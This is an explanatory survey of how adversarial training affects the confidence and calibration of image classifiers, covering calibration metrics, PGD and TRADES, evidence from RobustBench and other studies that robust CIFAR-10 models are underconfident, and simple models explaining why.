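# Confidence and calibration of adversarially trained classifiers

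## What do calibration and adversarial training mean, and how is confidence measured?

Adversarial training is a method of making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. An attacker who knows how an image classifier works can often change its answer from "cat" to "dog" by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the developer generates these examples while the classifier is still learning and trains it to label them correctly.

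Along with its answer, a classifier gives a confidence, a number that people tend to read as the probability that the answer is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) describes two uses for this number. A self-driving car could rely on its other sensors when the network that detects obstacles has low confidence, and a diagnostic system could pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. Both uses depend on the confidence being close to the actual probability that the answer is right. Adversarial training changes both the answers and the confidence, even on images that nobody has attacked, and whether the change in confidence is an improvement depends a good deal on how one measures it.

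### From logits to confidence

A neural network that chooses among K classes ends in K numbers, the logits, which can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is its probability. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the logits for cat, dog and frog are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts "cat" with 67% confidence. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by a number above 1 spreads them apart, which raises the confidence but doesn't change the prediction.

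This formula does not ensure that 67% is a true probability. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower it by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues give this as one reason why large modern networks often have confidence above their accuracy on new images.

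### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: out of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. A test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so in practice one sorts them into bins, for example 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) then compares accuracy and mean confidence within each bin:

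ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the m-th bin, nₘ is the number of predictions in it, and n is the total number of predictions. If 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with 95% mean confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 40 fall in a bin with 65% mean confidence and 75% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal mean that confidence exceeds accuracy, and bars above it mean the opposite. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

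The ECE does not show the direction of the error. In the example above, one bin is overconfident and the other underconfident, and overall mean confidence (83%) is almost equal to accuracy (84%). *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a signed version of the ECE that distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, an effect that *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes as severe. One reason is that opposite errors within a single bin cancel out. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) found that 15 bins understated the error for some of their models because most of the confidences fell into one or two bins, so they used 100 bins instead. ECE values from papers with different binning are therefore only roughly comparable.

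Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. Wenger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always reports 50% confidence on a two-class problem with equally common classes. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the user no information.

The Brier score detects this case. For each input, it takes the difference between each class probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), squares the differences and adds them up. The score is the average over all inputs, and lower is better. The 50% classifier scores 0.5, while a two-class classifier that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.18, although both have an ECE of zero. However, the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a less accurate model may score worse even when it is better calibrated. The same is true of the average cross-entropy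 on test data, usually called negative log-likelihood. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports both alongside the ECE to check that its findings do not depend on one metric.

### Correcting confidence: temperature scaling and label smoothing

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for poor calibration. After training, it divides all the logits by a single positive number T before the softmax. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 67% to 51%, and T = 0.5 raises it to 87%. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. T is usually chosen to minimize the negative log-likelihood on a validation set of labelled images held back from training. Guo and colleagues applied this method to a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

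The chosen temperature T shows whether the model was overconfident (T above 1) or underconfident (T below 1). Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) stress in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* that a single temperature pushes every confidence in the same direction, whether the prediction is right or wrong. They propose predicting a separate temperature for each input.

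Label smoothing intervenes during training instead. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing mixes this target with an even spread over all K classes:

smoothed targetₖ = (1 − α) · targetₖ + α / K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, a setting that *probly* (2026) still uses in its benchmark of uncertainty methods, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5. Widening the gap further raises the loss, whereas with ordinary targets a wider gap always lowers it.

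Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared label smoothing with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, one of their networks had an ECE of 15.0% with ordinary training, 2.4% with label smoothing at α = 0.05, and 2.1% with temperature scaling at T = 1.9. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, temperature scaling was clearly better, with an ECE of 2.2% against 3.5% for label smoothing, though they had not tuned α extensively. Both methods helped by lowering the confidence of overconfident networks, so more label smoothing would be the wrong correction for an underconfident one.

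### Confidence as a way of ranking inputs

Some uses of confidence require only that wrong answers get lower values than right ones. The standard measure of this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct predictions with confidence above a threshold against the share of errors above it, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. A value of 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every error, and 0.5 means that confidence separates the two no better than chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged even though it would make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated.

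The same measure works for separating familiar inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the largest softmax probability as the score for both tasks. It also reports the average confidence on wrong predictions, as a warning that this probability can mislead when read on its own, even where it ranks inputs usefully.

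Selective classification uses the ranking to decide when to abstain. The classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Raising the threshold normally lowers both, and a risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve: maximising coverage at an acceptable risk, or minimising risk at a required coverage.

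In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested this approach on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. Their network classified about 93.5% of validation images correctly. An algorithm then used labelled data to find a threshold that would keep the error rate at or below 1% with probability 99.9%. On separate test images, the classifier answered 79% of the time, and 0.9% of its answers were wrong. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones, which may not be true of an attacker's inputs.

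### Adversarial training and the attacks behind it

A threat model specifies what the attacker may do, and therefore what a classifier should withstand. The two most common threat models limit the size of the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the image. Under the l-infinity threat model, the attacker may change every pixel value by at most a fixed amount ε. Under the l2 threat model, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

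*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses ε = 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On ImageNet it uses 4/255 for l-infinity. Each CIFAR-10 limit allows changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.7, well over 0.5, while an l2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, far more than 8/255. So a result on confidence under one threat model need not carry over to the other.

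Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the parameters of the network, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, S for the set that the threat model allows, and L for the loss. The inner problem is the attacker's: find the allowed perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer problem is the developer's: find parameters that keep even this worst loss small. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images it computes perturbations against the current network, and then updates the parameters as if the perturbed images were the training data.

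Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an l-infinity threat model, PGD starts from the image or from a random point within the allowed distance, ε. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it. If a pixel is then more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to that limit (the projection). It repeats these updates, typically 10 or 20 times. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

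To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, at a time when attacks had reduced the accuracy of many other defences to nearly zero.

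TRADES, the best-known variant, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The loss has one term for each part:

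L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, x′ ranges over the perturbed versions of x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), which is zero only if the two sets of class probabilities p and q are identical. Zhang and colleagues state the second term for a general loss and allow its two arguments to be swapped. Both *THAT* (2021) and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) note that the KL form is the usual one for many classes. In deriving TRADES, Zhang and colleagues also use the learning-theory term "calibrated surrogate loss", which means a loss whose minimisation also minimises classification error and is unrelated to agreement between confidence and accuracy.

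The second term of TRADES penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities before and after the attack, even if the predicted class stays the same, so it directly affects confidence. It does not use the correct label. The weight 1/λ sets how much this term counts relative to the first. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 1 gave 88.6% clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and 49.1% robust accuracy (under a 20-step PGD attack). A weight of 6 gave 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy.

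Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons PGD fails: a badly chosen fixed step size, and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when confidence is very close to 1. Their method, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks found no adversarial example. The first two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. On more than 50 published models,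 AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. It has since become the usual minimum test.

### Two meanings of "overconfident"

The literature uses the word "overconfident" in two ways, and much apparent disagreement about adversarially trained models comes from mixing them up.

Papers use "overconfident" in two ways. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) calls a model overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and Croce and colleagues similarly treat a best temperature below 1 as a sign of underconfidence. Wenger and colleagues instead define overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence as the mean of 1 minus confidence on correct ones. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues apply these latter definitions to adversarially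 trained models in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022). It is clearer to use "overconfident" and "underconfident" only for confidence above or below accuracy, and to call the other quantity "confidence on errors".

An exact identity, which Wenger and colleagues derive, connects the two:

mean confidence − accuracy = (confidence on errors × error rate) − (doubt on correct answers × accuracy)

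Mean confidence is the confidence on errors times the error rate, plus the confidence on correct answers times the accuracy. Replacing the confidence on correct answers with 1 minus the doubt, then subtracting the accuracy from both sides, gives the identity. Wenger and colleagues also prove that the ECE is at least as large as the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

An invented example shows how far the two meanings can diverge. The standard model has had ordinary training, and the robust model adversarial training.

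| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Confidence on correct answers | 98.7% | 70% |
| Confidence on errors | 75% | 45% |
| Confidence on errors × error rate | 3.75 points | 6.75 points |
| Doubt on correct answers × accuracy | 1.24 points | 25.5 points |
| Mean confidence − accuracy | +2.5 points | −18.75 points |

The standard model is overconfident by 2.5 points. The robust model is underconfident by 18.75 points, so its ECE must be at least that large, but its confidence on errors is much lower, at 45% against 75%. A paper could therefore truthfully report either that adversarial training removed overconfidence or that it made calibration much worse. Most of the robust model's gap comes from low confidence on correct answers, because correct answers are so common. Temperature scaling with a T below 1 could close the gap, but it would also raise confidence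 on errors.

High confidence on errors is not always a fault, either. Wenger and colleagues consider a task so noisy that the best possible answer is right only 75% of the time. A classifier that outputs the true probabilities has 75% confidence on every input, including those it misclassifies. Its overconfidence is therefore 0.75 by the second definition, even though its probabilities are exactly right.

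The ECE can be misleading on attacked inputs. If an attack succeeds on every image, accuracy is zero and the ECE equals the mean confidence. Any model with low confidence then gets a good score, even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones on other inputs. Grabinski and colleagues therefore warn that ECE values are hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, and strong attacks push many models below that level.

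## Are adversarially trained image classifiers underconfident on clean images?

On CIFAR-10, most adversarially trained classifiers are underconfident on clean images. The evidence comes mainly from two surveys of publicly released robust models, which report similar calibration errors for robust models but very different ones for standard models. Croce and colleagues found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 21% for robust models, compared with 4% for a standard model. Grabinski and colleagues, who took their robust models from the same leaderboard, reported an average ECE of 0.19 for robust models and 0.67 for standard ones. The 0.67 figure cannot be an ordinary ECE.

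### What RobustBench measured

RobustBench has a leaderboard and a collection of downloadable models. When Croce and colleagues analysed calibration, the collection held 39 CIFAR-10 models for the l-infinity threat model and 17 for l2. All were variants of ResNet or WideResNet, two related families of convolutional network.

Croce and colleagues computed the ECE on clean images with 15 equal-width bins, then searched temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 for the one that minimized it. Minimizing the ECE directly, rather than the usual negative log-likelihood, is easy with only one parameter, but the resulting ECE is slightly too low if the same images are used for both the search and the measurement. They mention no separate validation set.

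For most of the l-infinity models, the best temperature was below 1, which means that their confidence was too low. For example, if a model with 87% accuracy is underconfident in every bin and has an ECE of 21%, its average confidence is 66%.

The worst case was a model by Pang and colleagues, with an ECE of 70%. Its accuracy is about 85%, so its average confidence must be near 15%, compared with 10% for a uniform prediction over the ten classes. This probably has less to do with adversarial training than with the model's hypersphere embedding, which normalises the features and the weights of the last layer. If both have length 1, every logit lies between −1 and 1, and confidence cannot exceed about 45% unless the model scales the logits up. Grabinski and colleagues also found unusually low confidence in a standard model with the same design. However, this outlier does not explain the overall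 result. If the 21% average covers all 39 models, leaving this one out lowers it only to about 20%.

Temperature scaling closed much but not all of the gap between robust and standard models. A developer with some labelled images can therefore correct most of the underconfidence on clean inputs without retraining.

### The l2 models and the overconfident exceptions

In their main text, Croce and colleagues write that l2 models can be better calibrated than standard ones, an advantage that disappears after temperature scaling. This is true of very few models. According to their appendix, most l2 models are underconfident too, and have a higher ECE than the standard model both before and after scaling. Only two did better:

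- A model by Engstrom and colleagues had an ECE of 1.41% before scaling, against 3.71% for the standard model.
- A model by Gowal and colleagues had an ECE of 1.00% after scaling, against 1.11% for the standard model.

The second difference is too small to mean much, because chance moves a measured accuracy of 95% by about 0.2 percentage points on 10,000 test images. So in one case, an l2 model is clearly better calibrated than the standard model, which shows that robust training doesn't always produce underconfidence.

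The only overconfident robust models were an l-infinity model and an l2 model by Ding and colleagues, and an l2 model by Rony and colleagues. All three were trained with methods that maximise the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Ordinary adversarial training instead uses perturbations up to a fixed limit. The l-infinity model has only 41% robust accuracy, compared with 53% for the TRADES model on the same leaderboard, so it is weak evidence that a model can be highly robust without being underconfident.

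### The comparison of 71 pairs

Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 robust models from the l-infinity leaderboard: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet. They compared each one with a standard model of the same architecture. They trained the standard CIFAR models themselves for 125 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version of each with the highest validation accuracy. Their own training worked poorly on ImageNet, so they used publicly available standard models for that dataset.

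This design has an advantage over the RobustBench analysis, which compared many different architectures with a single standard model. But the paired models differ in more than adversarial training, because the standard models were trained without external data even when their robust counterparts used it. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, yet in 10 of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs the robust model is more accurate on clean images. In one pair, the robust model reaches 92.2% and the standard model only 87.9%.

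On clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard models were highly confident in both their correct and incorrect predictions. The robust models were generally less confident in both. This agrees with what Croce and colleagues found, but the two studies' results differ on expected calibration error (ECE).

### Why the ECE of 0.67 cannot be right

Overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the model's error rate. In an overconfident bin, confidence is above accuracy, but it can't be above 1. The gap in that bin is therefore at most 1 minus its accuracy, which is the bin's error rate. Adding up the overconfident bins, each weighted by its share of predictions, gives

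Σ (nₘ / n) · (conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)) ≤ Σ (nₘ / n) · (1 − acc(Bₘ)) ≤ error rate

An overconfident model with 95% accuracy can have an ECE of at most 5%, which it reaches if it gives every prediction 100% confidence.

Grabinski and colleagues list the clean accuracy of every standard model, so the bound is easy to check against their averages:

| Dataset | Mean accuracy of the standard models | Highest mean ECE that overconfidence allows | Reported mean ECE |
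|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 31% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is more than eight times the limit. The CIFAR-100 figure is also over it, though only slightly.

Underconfident bins could in principle make up the difference, but only if the standard models had very low confidence. On CIFAR-10, overconfident bins can contribute at most 0.08 of the 0.67 calibration error, which leaves 0.59 for underconfident ones. Average confidence would then be at most 0.92 + 0.08 − 0.59, or 41%, which is incompatible with the high confidence that Grabinski and colleagues describe in the same models. The 0.67 is also far from the 3.71% calibration error that Croce and colleagues measured for their standard CIFAR-10 model.

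The likeliest explanation is a different metric under the same name. Grabinski and colleagues define the calibration error in a general form:

ECEₚ = ( average of |confidence − accuracy|ᵖ )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ECE. A larger p gives more weight to large gaps, and as p goes to infinity only the bin with the largest gap counts. They allow any p from 0 to infinity, but do not state which p or how many bins they used.

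No gap between confidence and accuracy is larger than 1, so raising it to a power p above 1 cannot increase it. For an overconfident model, ECEₚ is therefore at most the error rate to the power 1/p. With an error rate of 7.8%, ECE₂ is at most 28%. Reaching 67% would require p above 6, and the only common metric with p that high is the worst-bin error. A standard model could also easily score badly on that metric, because it makes so few predictions with middling confidence that some bins hold only a handful of images, and a few mistakes there can produce a very large gap.

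The 19% that Grabinski and colleagues report for robust models fits this explanation poorly. The gap in the worst bin can never be smaller than the ordinary ECE, which Croce and colleagues found to be 21% for robust models, so the worst-bin gap should be at least that high. The two sets of models are not identical, so this doesn't rule the explanation out, but an error in the calculation is also possible. It remains unclear which metric Grabinski and colleagues used, and they describe the software package they released only as a collection of models.

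The 0.67 should therefore not count as evidence that adversarial training improves calibration. The 0.19 for robust models is no more reliable, since it presumably comes from the same calculation, and its closeness to the RobustBench average may be a coincidence. Even if the metric were sound, the CIFAR-100 comparison would show very little, because the difference between the two groups is much smaller than the variation within each. An earlier workshop version of the study by Grabinski and colleagues reports a clean ECE of 0.296 for robust models and 0.308 for standard ones, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.13.

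### Lower confidence on errors fits underconfidence

The finding in the study's title, that robust models are "less over-confident", refers to their lower confidence on errors and does not depend on the doubtful ECE values. Lower confidence on errors is compatible with underconfidence and contributes to it, because it lowers mean confidence without changing accuracy.

In the workshop version of their paper, Grabinski and colleagues concluded that adversarial training "provides better calibrated models". In the later conference version, they wrote that robust models are not always better calibrated than standard ones, especially on clean data, but are consistently less overconfident, as they define it. With this change, the two surveys mostly agree. Adversarial training lowers confidence on both right and wrong answers, and since right answers are far more common on clean CIFAR-10 images,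 the usual result is underconfidence.

The robust models' lower confidence did not make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones on clean images, so it does not help a user who only wants to set aside doubtful predictions on those images. Averaged over all models, the receiver operating characteristic curves of robust and standard models were very similar. For the few individual models with published values, the standard model did slightly better. A standard WideResNet-28-10 had an AUROC of 0.93, while two robust models based on the same architecture had 0.88 and 0.90.

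### ImageNet

The ImageNet results suggest the opposite. Grabinski and colleagues compared five robust models (three ResNet-50s, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50-2) with the corresponding standard models. The robust models were less confident in their errors and had a lower ECE, but Grabinski and colleagues warn that five models are too few for a general conclusion. On clean images, confidence again separated right from wrong predictions best for the standard model.

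Another reason for caution is that the ECE on ImageNet may have the same problem as on CIFAR-10. The bar chart in the workshop version by Grabinski and colleagues has no printed values, but its axis for clean images runs up to 0.5, and the standard models have the highest bars. The least accurate of these models has an error rate of about 30%, so overconfidence alone could not produce a bar near the top of the chart. Standard models can also be underconfident, for instance after heavy label smoothing, but that would be hard to reconcile with the high confidence on errors that Grabinski and colleagues report for the same models.

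The other is that it is unclear which standard model Grabinski and colleagues used. They give the clean accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 as 76.1% in one table and 80.4% in another. They measured the first on 10,000 images, too many for chance to explain a four-point gap. The two numbers probably belong to differently trained versions of the network, which may well differ in calibration too.

### Pooling and activation functions

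Grabinski and colleagues also suggest that some building blocks of a network affect its confidence. The first is pooling, which reduces the resolution of the image. Ordinary pooling can cause aliasing, which turns fine detail into false coarse patterns. Frequency low cut pooling, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier, is meant to avoid this. An adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 with this pooling had high confidence on correct answers and lower confidence on errors, with little spread in either. Confidence was much more widely spread in a robust model by Rebuffi and colleagues that had the same architecture but standard pooling. The AUROC on clean images was 0.89 with frequency low cut pooling and 0.85 with standard pooling.

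These two models come from different projects with different training procedures, so pooling may not be the cause. In a comparison of several pooling methods combined with adversarial training, frequency low cut pooling had an advantage on attacked images but was only about as good as the baseline on clean images.

There is even less evidence on activation functions, which determine how each unit in a network responds to its input. All but one of the robust models used the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The exception, by Dai and colleagues, used a function whose shape the network learns during training. This model was highly confident when correct and much less confident when wrong. Its AUROC on clean images was 0.90, against 0.88 for a ReLU model by Carmon and colleagues. Grabinski and colleagues call this evidence sparse, and such a small difference between two separately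 developed models could have many causes.

These AUROC values don't measure underconfidence. High confidence on correct answers would reduce underconfidence on clean images, so the idea is worth testing. A proper test would be to train the same network several times with the same data and attack, changing only the pooling or the activation function, and measure the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

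### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Both surveys are several years old, and neither includes vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They include some early robust models trained with generated images, but report no separate average for them.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 publicly available ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and transformers. They compared adversarially trained models with their standard counterparts, using a calibration error that combines the ordinary ECE with an adaptive version in which every bin holds the same number of predictions. The adversarially trained models tended to have higher calibration error, which they note contrasts with the improvement that Grabinski and colleagues reported for ResNets.

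This weakens the case that adversarial training improves calibration on ImageNet, but it isn't strong evidence that adversarial training makes calibration worse. Hesse and colleagues call the result a trend and leave calibration out of their summary of what adversarial training improves and impairs. Their metric also does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared recent adversarial training methods under much more controlled conditions. They trained every model themselves on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using the same architectures, data augmentation and training budget for each method, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They measured how well a model's uncertainty separates its errors from its correct predictions, but did not measure calibration. Their main metric, AUGRC, is the share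 of all inputs that a model both answers and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of inputs it answers), so lower is better.

With basic data augmentation on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training and TRADES reached almost the same clean accuracy, 85.1% and 84.5%. Their AUGRC on clean images was 2.8% and 3.8%. The metric can be converted into an AUROC with the formula

AUGRC = accuracy × error rate × (1 − AUROC) + (error rate)² / 2

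This gives an AUROC of about 0.87 for standard adversarial training and 0.80 for TRADES. Two robust models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how useful their confidence is, even on clean images. The difference also depends on how the training images are augmented. With Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, the AUGRC values were much closer (3.1% and 3.3%). With AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of transformations, TRADES had the lower AUGRC.

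Sournac and colleagues did not include a standard model in this comparison, so their results do not show whether adversarial training made the ranking worse. Their results also do not show whether newer robust models are still underconfident. The clearest evidence on that point is still the 2021 RobustBench analysis, but its 21% average describes only ResNets and WideResNets on CIFAR-10.

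## Why does adversarial training lower confidence?

Adversarial training computes its loss on attacked images, so it fits the model's confidence to those images. Attacked images are harder to classify than clean ones, so confidence that is right for them is too low for clean images. A small artificial problem shows this effect exactly. It is less certain how much the effect explains about deep networks, because image classes do not overlap the way the two classes in this problem do.

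### A case with an exact solution

Suppose that two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common and that the input x is a single number. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with variance s². Its mean is μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. The model is logistic:

p(+1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

The model's only parameter is the slope w. As long as w is positive, the model predicts +1 whenever x is positive, and increasing w makes it more confident without changing its predictions.

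The true probability of each class follows from Bayes' rule. At a given x, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class densities is

[ (x + μ)² − (x − μ)² ] / 2s² = 2μx / s²

so the model is calibrated when w = 2μ/s². Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which means that ordinary training with unlimited data arrives at this slope.

Now let an attacker shift x by up to ε, where ε is smaller than μ. For an input from class +1, the loss rises as x falls, so the worst shift is always the full ε towards the other class. The attack therefore moves the class means to μ − ε and −(μ − ε) and leaves the variance alone. Adversarial training solves the same problem as before with the classes closer together, and its slope is

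w = 2(μ − ε) / s²

With this slope, the model is calibrated on attacked inputs and underconfident on clean ones. Temperature scaling with T = (μ − ε)/μ restores the clean slope. This T is below 1, like the best temperatures Croce and colleagues found for most robust networks.

With μ = s = 1 and ε = 0.5, ordinary training gives a slope of 2 and adversarial training a slope of 1. At x = 1, the adversarially trained model has 73% confidence, although 88% of the clean inputs there belong to class +1. Averaged over all inputs, the two models compare as follows:

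| | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both models | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Mean confidence after ordinary training | 84.1% | 79.6% |
| Mean confidence after adversarial training | 73.5% | 69.1% |

The adversarially trained model is underconfident at every x except zero, so its ECE on clean inputs equals the difference between its accuracy and its mean confidence, which is 10.6 points. A temperature of 0.5 removes this error but makes the model overconfident under attack.

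Both models have their decision boundary at x = 0, so they have the same clean accuracy as each other and the same accuracy under attack. Adversarial training has lowered confidence here without changing accuracy or robustness. The lower confidence may still be appropriate for inputs that are hard for other reasons. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images tended to fall as the training ε grew.

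### Theories that do not assume normal distributions

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, derive a similar result for any two-class problem. Take an input that belongs to class A with true probability z, and let α be the probability that the model gives to A. Suppose that an attacker can lower the predicted probability of the correct class by β, whichever class that is. The expected loss under attack is

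−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β)

and it is lowest at α = z − β(2z − 1). Another way to write this is

α − ½ = (1 − 2β)(z − ½)

so the attack shrinks the distance between the prediction and 50% by a factor of 1 − 2β. If the true probability is 90% and β is 0.1, the best prediction is 82%.

The derivation treats β as a constant, but in practice β depends on the model and changes during training. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. The argument also has a gap when the label is certain (z = 1), because the second term of the loss vanishes and nothing in the formula then stops α from rising to 1. The argument is therefore strongest for ambiguous inputs, but most photographs in a dataset like CIFAR-10 are not ambiguous.

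*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes the lower confidence to the training loss. Adversarial training compares the prediction at a perturbed input x′ with the label of the original input x. This rewards the model for giving all inputs near x the same class probabilities, even where the true probabilities differ, so a model that outputs the true probabilities generally does not minimize the loss.

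Pang and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-dimensional, two-class problem and a small neural network. Even with 60,000 training examples, the network's probabilities did not converge to the true ones. A modified loss, which compares the prediction at x′ with the true probabilities at x′, brought them much closer. Both runs used the same data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the difference. For real images, nobody knows the true probabilities, so Pang and colleagues have to approximate their loss.

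### Why networks behave as if image classes overlapped

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that, with unlimited data, this distortion disappears if the best possible prediction is constant across all allowed perturbations of each input. Ordinary and adversarial training then have the same optimum. The example with two normal distributions violates this condition because the true probability of class +1 ranges from 73% to 95% within 0.5 of x = 1.

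Photographs of different classes are probably well separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examines four image datasets and finds that images of different classes lie much further apart than the usual perturbation limit ε. It also proves that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on data separated in this way. Such a classifier could also be fully confident. Overlap between classes is therefore a poor explanation for the underconfidence of robust networks on CIFAR-10.

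A better explanation is that real networks fall far short of this ideal classifier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Ledda and colleagues tested has a robust accuracy of 71%. An attacker can still make the network confuse many images whose classes are well separated in pixel space, and this has the same effect on the loss as overlap. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about cross-entropy. Because the network gets more inputs wrong under attack, smaller differences between its logits, which reflect the lower certainty, give a lower loss than large ones.

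This explains the low confidence on attacked images. Low confidence carries over to clean images because robust networks are smooth, meaning their outputs change slowly as the input changes. Suppose any perturbation the threat model allows can change the gap between the two largest logits by at most 1. If an attacker can reach a point where the two logits are equal, the gap at the clean image is at most 1, so the network's confidence there is at most 73%. A smooth network can be highly confident in an image only if the gap stays fairly large at every nearby point.

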